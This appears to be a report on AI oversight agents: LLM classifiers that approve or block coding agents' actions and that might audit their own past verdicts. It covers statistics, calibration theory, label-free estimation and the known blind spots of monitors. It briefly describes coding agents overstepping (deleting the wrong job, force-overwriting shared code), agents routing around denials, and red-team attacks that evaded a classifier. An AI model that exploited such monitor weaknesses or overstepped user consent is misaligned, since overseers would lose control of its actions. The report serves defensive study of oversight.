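# Can an AI Oversight Agent Find and Correct Its Own Biases by Reviewing Its Past Decisions?

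## What a self-reviewing oversight agent does and how its errors are measured

An oversight agent is an AI system that approves, blocks, flags or scores what another AI system does. Companies use such agents because AI systems now act faster than people can check them. A coding agent can ask for dozens or hundreds of permissions in a day, and any of those actions might delete files, leak a password or damage a live database. In most experiments the oversight agent is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs. Its decisions, called verdicts, can be stored as a long record. Researchers have begun to ask whether the agent can study that record, find its repeated mistakes and make better decisions afterwards.

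Two coding products use oversight agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier built on a language model checks risky actions before they run, in place of a human. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions it should stop, including one where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. At OpenAI, a second agent reviews any action that would take the coding agent Codex outside its sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.

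Both companies say their own staff examine and fix the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose instead that such an agent reviewed its own verdicts after a month of work.

### The review loop

The agent starts from its decision record, which holds what it saw in each case, its verdict, its written reasons and anything learned later. OpenAI's team, for instance, tracks approval and rejection rates, user overrides and the commands that often go to review. These figures do not show whether a verdict was right. The agent also needs an outcome label, which is independent information about the case, such as an engineer's report of a deleted branch or a security team's finding that a blocked command was harmless. A user's approval is a poor substitute because many users probably click without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission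 prompts in Claude Code.

Next, the agent compares its verdicts with the labels and counts its errors. Some cases never get a label because the agent blocked the action and it never ran. Developers can partly fill this gap with an audit sample, in which an independent source labels a random selection of past cases. This takes many labels when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in fifty is dangerous, a sample of 500 holds about ten dangerous actions, and an agent that missed two of the ten could have a true miss rate from about 6% to 50%.

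The next step is to diagnose the errors by finding what the wrong verdicts have in common. Anthropic's staff did this by hand. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a forced overwrite of shared code.

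The agent uses its diagnosis to propose a change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a working prompt for this step that has one model rewrite a judge's instructions. The rewriting model is given the judge's score and the judge's own description of how it decides, but no individual cases. It may change at most two sentences, and it must first undo its previous edit if that edit made results worse.

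A person or system must then accept or reject the proposed change. The fairer test uses a held-out set of labelled cases that played no part in proposing or choosing the change. A selection set, the cases used to choose among candidate changes, is not enough because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Anthropic describes a held-out test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo sent Anthropic attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic hardened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

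After that, the agent monitors the results, because the cases it reviews will change. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials it receives, so a stricter reviewer changes what the coding agent tries next. The second month's actions are therefore not a new sample from the same distribution as the first month's.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

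Machine-learning researchers call this kind of arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn. The inner loop decides cases. The outer loop looks across many decided cases and changes how the inner loop decides. Write $x_i$ for a past case, $y_i$ for its outcome label and $\omega$ for everything about the agent that a review may alter. The inner loop produces a verdict $f(x_i;\omega)$, and the outer loop looks for

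$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_i L\big(f(x_i;\omega),\, y_i\big),$$

where $L$ puts a price on each wrong verdict. In the classical version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the inner loop is itself a training run on one task, and the outer loop tunes the settings of that training over a whole set of tasks. An oversight agent usually learns nothing while it decides a single case, so the learning all happens in the outer loop. Everything then depends on the labels $y_i$. If the agent fills them in from its own opinion, the procedure rewards it for agreeing with itself.

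Meta-learning goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis on learning how to learn. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) quotes a later definition by Schaul and Schmidhuber, in which an algorithm uses its experience to change a learning method so that the method learns better from further experience. Researchers have since used the term loosely, as *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) points out, and an agent that rewrites its own checklist is meta-learning only in a loose sense.

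An outer loop can change four things in an oversight agent: its instructions, its memory of past cases, its decision threshold (the level of suspicion at which it blocks) and the weights of the underlying model. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into prompt, memory and parameters. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) also include tools and the way an agent organises its work. This report lists the threshold separately because an overseer must turn a degree of suspicion into a decision to block or not.

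*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks agents' actions and mainly updates its memory, storing some of its verdicts as precedents and turning others into fixed rules. When Yang replayed streams of test cases through it, accuracy on the cases that reached its LLM judge rose from 71% to 80%. *VERA* (2026) updates a judge's weights using newly verified verdicts. The categories overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic sets the threshold of its classifier's first stage through the instructions, which tell it to err on the side of blocking.

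Related research gives the job of reviewing verdicts to a separate model. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) call a model that evaluates other judges' verdicts a meta-judge. They observe that such verdicts are rarely checked except by comparing them with human labels. A self-reviewing agent has to do both jobs, making the verdicts and evaluating them.

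### Counting the errors

Suppose the agent gave verdicts on 10,000 actions in its month, and independent reviewers labelled every action, finding 200 dangerous and 9,800 harmless. No real team could afford to label them all, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Agent blocked | Agent approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 160 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct approvals) | 9,800 |
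| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

In this confusion matrix, the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the agent let through, 40 out of 200 or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocked, 98 out of 9,800 or 1%. Precision is the share of blocks that were justified, 160 out of 258 or 62%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than a third of the blocks were mistakes, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is 98.6%, only slightly higher than the 98% that an agent would score by approving everything.

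Error rates also depend on the cases used to measure them. Anthropic found that its complete classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which a coding agent had overstepped. The second rate is imprecise because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

### Bias and random error

The 40 misses might be random errors, which can occur in any case with some probability, or they might reflect a bias, which is a consistent error in one direction on a particular kind of case. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 dangerous actions, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. If the misses were random, about ten of the 40 would be in this group. If 25 are, the agent missed half of these actions but only a tenth of the others, and chance no longer explains the gap. The agent is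 biased towards treating an earlier approval as if it still applied.

Repeating a case also helps distinguish random error from bias. Random error varies between runs, so a vote over several runs removes much of it, while a bias recurs each time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to audit restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and ran every case three times. The two Claude Opus models changed their verdict between runs in about 1% of cases, yet they wrongly rejected between 22% and 37% of correct recommendations when the displayed reviews did not name the restaurant they described. An agent therefore learns very little about its biases from finding that it would decide its old cases the same way again.

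*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias more narrowly, as changes in verdict caused by an irrelevant feature such as length or layout. It treats failures of knowledge or reasoning separately, as judgment error. The wider meaning is more useful for an agent reviewing its record, since an agent that always misreads one kind of database command needs correcting whatever the cause. The paper still offers a good test, which adds an irrelevant feature to pairs of answers and counts how many verdicts change. If the changes were pure noise, about as many verdicts should turn from wrong to right as from right to wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's changes were heavily lopsided, with 1,087 verdicts turning wrong and 118 turning right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so noise probably accounts for a good part of its changed verdicts.

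### Discrimination and the decision threshold

An agent can improve its error counts without getting better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates this ability, called discrimination, from the agent's threshold for blocking. In this model, the agent gives each action a suspicion score. The scores for harmless actions form one bell curve, and the scores for dangerous actions form a second curve that is centered higher but overlaps the first. Discrimination is the distance between the centers of the curves, and the threshold is the score above which the agent blocks an action.

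With $H$ for the hit rate (one minus the miss rate), $F$ for the false-alarm rate and $z$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two quantities are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. The criterion $c$ locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and is positive when the agent is reluctant to block and negative when it blocks readily. For the month in the table, $H = 0.80$ and $F = 0.01$, which gives $d' = 3.17$ and $c = 0.74$. These formulas assume two normal curves of equal width. When the agent reports graded confidence, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends using the area under the ROC curve instead, which doesn't require that assumption. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous action gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly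 chosen harmless one.

Suppose the review changes only the threshold, lowering it so that the agent catches 90% of dangerous actions. With $d'$ fixed at 3.17, the false-alarm rate must rise to about 3%. Misses fall from 40 to 20, so developers who mostly hear about incidents will see half as many. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, accuracy rises from 89.5% to 93.5%. In the agent's actual work, false alarms rise from 98 to about 290 and total errors from 138 to about 310. That may still be a good trade if misses do serious harm, but the agent is no better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

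Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, produced this effect in real models. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more willing to act, then trained the original model to imitate the adjusted copy. The criterion moved in all four models they tested, and discrimination did not change significantly. Accuracy on outside tests rose by up to six points where a model had started too reluctant to act, and usually fell or stayed level where it had started too willing. The models were mainly deciding whether to use a tool or ask a question, not whether to block another agent, but the same arithmetic applies.

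The reverse also happens. When Chen and colleagues attached longer and more confident accounts of the checking behind each recommendation, their overseers' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The overseers still caught nearly every planted error, and $d'$ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. But their criterion shifted from −0.94 to −1.58, and the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose with it, from 39% to 60%. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure might buy a more capable model when the problem was the criterion.

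Some changes affect both $c$ and $d'$. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage with a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags, and together they have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. By the formulas, adding the second stage moves $c$ from −0.07 to 0.85 and $d'$ from 2.9 to 3.6. It makes the threshold for blocking much higher, and the reasoning seems to improve discrimination somewhat too. These estimates are rough because the misses come from those 52 real cases and the false alarms from a separate set of ordinary traffic.

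### Calibration

The right threshold depends on how harmful each type of error is. If a miss does harm $C_M$ and a false alarm does harm $C_F$, the agent should block whenever its probability of danger exceeds $C_F/(C_F + C_M)$. If a miss is fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%.

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the actions it gives a 6% chance of being dangerous, about 6% should turn out to be dangerous. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. An agent that gave every dangerous action a 51% chance of being dangerous and every harmless action a 49% chance would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

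Calibration matters for self-review because an agent looking for its own mistakes would naturally start with its least confident verdicts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 reported an average confidence of 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one, so searching its least confident verdicts would turn up many errors. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next averaged 94.4 and 94.9, so the same search would find almost none.

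### Common biases of LLM judges

Zheng and colleagues described the first three biases of LLM judges in 2023, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) traces how the list has grown since. The table lists five that come up often, with results from two tests. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict becomes wrong after a feature that triggers the bias is added. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge picks the right answer when the wrong one has that feature. For position bias, they measured how often the judge gives the same verdict when the order of the answers is swapped.

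| Bias | What the judge does | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct verdicts that turn wrong (Zhou and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6, right or consistent verdicts (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Prefers an answer for its place in the order | 9.6% | 87.4% |
| Length | Prefers the longer answer even if it is no better | 11.2% | 94.0% |
| Authority | Trusts citations and credentials, including invented ones | 3.1% | 78.8% |
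| Formatting | Prefers a polished layout even if the content is wrong | 22.1% | 97.6% |
| Agreement with a stated view (sycophancy) | Sides with an opinion that the user has expressed | 8.1% | not tested |

The two tests rank the biases almost in opposite order, with authority doing the least damage in one and the most in the other. The tests used different models and materials. For authority, Yin and colleagues took questions that invite common misconceptions and added fabricated research to support the false answers. A figure for "the authority bias of LLM judges" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

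Most of these tests ask a judge to compare two answers, while an oversight agent usually rules on a single action, so position bias has little effect. The other biases can still operate through the text that accompanies the action, though not always in the expected direction. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts made overseers more suspicious. Anthropic removes the coding agent's own messages before its classifier receives a case, so that the agent cannot argue that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier. An agent reviewing its own record can similarly be swayed by its own written reasons. It is also subject to self-preference (rating its own outputs above equally good ones from others) and self-attribution bias (rating an action more kindly when the conversation presents it as the judge's own).

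## Mathematical results on what a decision record can reveal

Reviewers produced the error counts in the month's table by labelling all 10,000 actions. Without their labels, the record contains only 258 blocks and 9,742 approvals. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely what an agent can learn from such a record, and how many labels it needs to learn the rest.

### Verdicts without labels

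Suppose all 258 blocked actions were dangerous and all 9,742 approved actions were harmless, so every verdict was right. If instead 98 of the blocked actions were harmless and 40 of the approved ones were dangerous, as in the table, then 138 verdicts were wrong, yet the agent's record is identical. The record would also be identical if every blocked action was harmless and every approved action was dangerous, which would make every verdict wrong. A calculation that uses only the verdicts gives the same error rate in all three cases, so it can be right in at most one of them.

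Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for a panel of any number of language models whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Let $\theta$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, and let $p(u)$ be the frequency of a pattern of votes $u$, such as "block, block, approve". If the pattern has frequency $q_0(u)$ among harmless actions and $q_1(u)$ among dangerous ones, then

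$$p(u) = (1-\theta)\,q_0(u) + \theta\,q_1(u).$$

We can learn only $p$ from the votes. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ both equal $p$, the votes are unrelated to danger and the equation holds for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1, so the same votes fit a month with no dangerous actions and a month with only dangerous actions. Assuming that dangerous actions attract at least as many votes to block as harmless ones does not rule out this case, because the two could attract equally many. Any method that produces valid 95% confidence intervals for $\theta$ in this case, whatever the true $\theta$, must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

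Even a little outside knowledge helps a lot. Suppose tests with known answers show that the agent catches at least 80% of dangerous actions and approves at least 99% of harmless ones. If it blocked 2.58% of the month's actions, the bounds that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive put the share that were dangerous between 1.6% and 3.2%. The true share in the example is 2%.

A real record also contains the actions and the agent's written reasons. On a second reading, the agent might notice that it allowed a coding agent to delete a different branch from the one the user named. The agent may well correct mistakes this way. But the proof also applies to the verdict from the second reading, so the agent cannot tell from the record alone whether it corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

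The same difficulty arises when developers already suspect a particular bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that compare two answers and tend to prefer the more elaborate one. A natural remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it, using a model in which the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(g_a - g_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big).$$

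Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $g$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if terse, $c$ is the bias towards elaboration and $\kappa$ is the preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether elaborate answers win because the judge is biased towards elaboration or because they are better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

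Xu and colleagues found two ways around this problem. One is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, which changes $x$ while $g$ stays fixed. The other is to use some trusted labels to test whether the correction helps. With ten or more labels, their test never wrongly switched the correction on in 6,000 decisions. The test is useful because the correction can do harm when there is no bias. It lowered the share of the best answers that an unbiased simulated judge found from 86% to 79%.

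### What a coherent agent expects of itself

An agent without labels could still report how reliable it believes it is. A theorem in A. P. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* explains why such a report is weak evidence of how reliable the agent is. Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he updates them by conditioning on what he learns.

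Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Y}_i$ be the probability of rain forecast the day before. Suppose we select days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "all days with a forecast close to 30%". Dawid showed that the forecaster must be certain in advance of being calibrated, meaning that the average of $Y_i - \hat{Y}_i$ over the selected days will approach zero as the number of selected days grows.

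The main idea of the proof is that each error has a mean of zero under the forecaster's own probabilities, whatever happened before, because the forecast $\hat{Y}_i$ is by definition his expectation of $Y_i$ given everything he knows. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, so the average error over a fixed set of $n$ days has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

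Any coherent forecaster has this certainty, regardless of skill. In a published reply, Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. That person also expects to be calibrated. So if an oversight agent is confident that 6% of the actions it rates at 6% are dangerous, its confidence is not evidence that it is right.

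The theorem also creates a problem for self-review. Suppose that over several years, 80% of daily temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's median forecast. By his own probabilities, each day had an independent 50% chance of doing so, so he must treat the run as a fluke and keep forecasting as before. If he adjusts his future forecasts to correct the pattern, he is no longer coherent, because those forecasts had already taken the past into account. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of an outside statistical system, and revise or replace them when they conflict with events.

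He left open whether some set of starting beliefs could guarantee calibration. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Whatever method a forecaster uses, the events he rates at 10% could happen 60% of the time. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens this result by showing that miscalibration is typical, in a topological sense, among possible data sequences.

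Kadane objected that the theorem requires a perfect memory and beliefs about every piece of information that might ever arrive. No person or language model meets these conditions, so the theorem does not predict what a real agent will report about itself. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns every outcome. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that when outcomes are missing, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if he regards the events as independent. An oversight agent often gets no feedback, and it has good reason to suspect that its probabilities might all be off in the same direction. A coherent agent in that position can doubt its own calibration, but it needs outcomes to find out whether it is calibrated.

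### Contradictions that prove an error

An agent can prove that it has made some mistakes if it contradicts itself. Suppose it rules on each case twice, and the two presentations differ only in ways that should not matter, such as the order of two answers or the wording of a summary. There are two possible verdicts and exactly one is right. Whenever the verdicts differ, one of them is therefore wrong. If they differ in a share $r$ of cases and both are wrong in a share $w$, the average error rate over all the verdicts is

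$$e = \frac{r}{2} + w \;\geq\; \frac{r}{2}.$$

The agent can observe $r$ but not $w$. An agent that approves everything has $r = 0$ but misses every dangerous action, so an agent can be perfectly consistent without being accurate.

The gap between the bound and the true error rate can be large. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer can look more appealing. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the order of the answers was reversed, so its average error rate had to be at least 16%. Its measured error rate was about 54%. MiniMax-M2.7, a stronger model, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so its average error rate was at least 7%. Judges that changed fewer verdicts were also much more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between flip rate and accuracy across the eight judges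 tested. Flip rates may therefore help in choosing between models, but this pattern comes from one dataset, and an agent cannot use it to calculate its own error rate.

The same arithmetic applies to two different judges. If they disagree on 30% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. The user sets a minimum standard, and a program checks every possible make-up of the unknown answer key. If none allows both judges to meet the standard, at least one must fall short, and the program raises an alarm.

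His example uses 25 pairs of chatbot replies, each graded as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. GPT-4 gave 5 wins to A, 10 to B and 10 ties. A human panel gave 4 to A, 18 to B and 3 ties. Suppose the user requires each grader to be right on more than 70% of the true A wins, of the true B wins and of the true ties. The panel marked only 3 ties and 4 wins for A, so there can be at most 4 true ties and 5 true wins for A. GPT-4 marked 10 wins for B, so there can be at most 14 true wins for B. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader must miss the requirement, and the alarm goes off.

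Corrada-Emmanuel's method is sound, but in this example he reports an alarm even at a standard of 50%, which his published counts do not support. If there were 6 true wins for A, 15 for B and 4 ties, the graders could disagree as they did and still both be right on at least two thirds of each kind.

An alarm does not identify which judge is at fault. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which don't show what caused a problem or how to fix it. The consistency alarms also never go off when judges agree on a wrong answer. If an oversight agent checks its work by consulting a copy of itself, most of its biases will probably lead both to the same wrong answer.

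### Estimating error rates from several judges' votes

With three or more judges and a strong assumption, it is possible to estimate each judge's error rate without any labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the method for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It alternates between two steps, which *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) writes out for automated classifiers. Applied to an oversight panel, it would work as follows:

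1. Give each action a provisional probability of being dangerous, for instance the share of judges who voted to block it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were labels, and calculate each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, as well as the overall share of dangerous actions.
3. Use those rates to recalculate each action's probability by Bayes' rule, so that accurate judges count for more.
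4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure may settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this problem by solving for the error rates directly. They assume more than half of the judges do better than chance, since otherwise the votes would fit equally well with "dangerous" and "harmless" swapped. They also assume the judges' errors are independent. Among the dangerous actions, for example, knowing that one judge missed an action must not make it more likely that another judge missed it.

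Independence is what makes the calculation possible. Let $J$ be a judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If errors are independent, the covariance between the votes of judges $j$ and $k$ is

$$c_{jk} = \theta(1-\theta)\,J_j J_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta(1-\theta)\,J_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

The right-hand side can be computed from the votes alone. A similar equation for all three votes together gives $\theta$. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that two judges are generally too few. Two judges can produce four vote patterns, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns (two rates for each judge and the share of dangerous actions). Three judges give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

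Suppose half the actions are dangerous, and each of three judges catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones. Then $J$ is 0.8 for each judge, the covariance between each pair of judges is 0.16, and the formula correctly gives $J = 0.8$. Now suppose judges 1 and 2 make exactly the same mistakes. Their covariance rises to 0.25, while the other two covariances stay at 0.16. The formula now gives $J = 1$ for judges 1 and 2 and $J = 0.64$ for judge 3, which would mean that the first two are never wrong and the third is wrong 18% of the time. In fact, all three are wrong 10% of the time.

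Torrance (1994), in a thesis on medical tests, found that shared errors usually make the dependent observers look better than they are and the independent ones look worse. She found the method most dangerous when the condition is rare and false positives are frequent, which is often the case for an oversight agent.

Language models share much of their training data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten LLM judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous errors like these cannot be detected from the votes alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a standard measure of disagreement in a panel, is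 zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

The method can tolerate some dependence. Jaffe and colleagues obtained competitive results on real data that did not quite satisfy the independence assumption. When Ameur and colleagues made the errors of simulated judges increasingly dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When people labelled a random 10% of cases, the error stayed below one point throughout. The method is least reliable when an agent asks itself the same question three times, because it will count the agent's recurring biases as accuracy.

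### How large an audit must be

An audit sample needs no assumption about how errors arise. If the true error rate is $p$ and reviewers label $n$ cases drawn at random, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an error rate of 5% and a sample of 500, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about two points either side of the estimate. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many labels.

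Finding a bias means comparing two groups of cases, which takes more labels. Suppose the agent wrongly blocks 10% of harmless database commands but only 5% of harmless file edits. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0475+0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430.$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called 80% power. All 430 cases in each group must be harmless actions, because only those can produce false alarms. Harmless actions are plentiful, but the same comparison for miss rates needs 430 dangerous actions in each group. If one action in fifty is dangerous, reviewers would have to label about 21,500 randomly chosen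 actions per group to find that many.

Reviewers can save some effort by sampling unevenly. For example, they might label every blocked action and one in twenty approved actions, then count each labelled approval twenty times. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every action has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, the best allocation reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with uniform sampling, though uneven sampling might help more where errors are rare and easy to locate.

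A self-reviewing agent will probably check its audit results often, and an ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate each time the agent calculates it. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated the interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 54% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for repeated checking, contained it every time in 99.5% of them. This guarantee requires the rate to stay the same during the audit. If the agent changes its own instructions halfway through, the earlier labels describe only how it behaved under the old instructions.

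### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Labels take more work to collect than verdicts, so researchers have looked for ways to combine the two. The simplest is to measure the agent's hit rate and false-alarm rate once, on a set of labelled actions, and use them to correct later counts. In the example, the agent blocked 2.58% of actions, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the corrected share of dangerous actions is $(2.58-1)/(80-1)$, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that the uncorrected share is biased unless the judge (here, the agent) is perfect, and that the correction reduces this bias when the labelled set is large enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found some uncorrected comparisons between two models that were accurate, but only because the judge's errors on the two models happened to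 cancel.

The correction fails when the cases change. Ameur and colleagues cite expert-labelled runs of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In their own partly simulated benchmark, they applied a judge's average rates to four agents with different habits, and in 250 attempts the corrected scores never put all four agents in the right order. More generally, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones are not enough to determine accuracy on the new cases without assumptions about what has changed. An oversight agent faces this problem whenever the coding agent it supervises learns to phrase its requests differently.

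Prediction-powered inference uses fresh labels and makes no assumptions about how good the predictions are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for fields such as astronomy and genomics. To apply it to self-review, let $y$ be 1 if a verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let $g$ be the agent's own opinion on the same question after a second look. With $N$ unlabelled verdicts and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

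$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(y_j - g_j).$$

The first term is the agent's estimate of its own error rate, and the second corrects that estimate using the audit. Suppose the agent's second look marks 1% of its verdicts as wrong, and in an audit of 500, reviewers find seven wrong verdicts where the agent had marked five. The correction is $2/500$, or 0.4 points, so the corrected estimate is 1.4%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second look is worthless, though it would then be noisier. *PPI++* (2023) prevents that by automatically choosing how much weight to give the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies $g$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$.

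Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that for yes-or-no judgments and random sampling, no unbiased method can use the verdicts to save more than a fraction $\rho^2$ of the labels, where $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between $g$ and $y$. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate at checking the work than the model was at doing it. In that case, the verdicts can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts there are.

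The reason is easiest to see when errors are rare, because $\rho^2$ is then roughly the share of marked verdicts that were wrong, multiplied by the share of wrong verdicts that were marked. The agent in the example made 138 mistakes. If it makes at least as many in its review, counting both the errors it overlooks and the correct verdicts it wrongly marks, then at most half of its marks can be right. The product is therefore at most about one half, and it is usually much lower. If the agent marks nothing, it saves no labels. If it marks 100 verdicts and 50 of those were wrong, $\rho^2$ is about 0.18, and it saves 18% of the labels.

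Self-review often meets this theorem's condition because the same model makes and checks the verdicts. Dorner and colleagues ran their experiments on models that are now old, but the theorem does not depend on the models used. On a multiple-choice test and a chatbot test, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped a little. The limit does not apply where checking is much easier than deciding, which may be true of some of an oversight agent's cases. For example, it is probably easier to see that a deleted branch was the wrong one after the user has complained.

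### Patching predictions group by group

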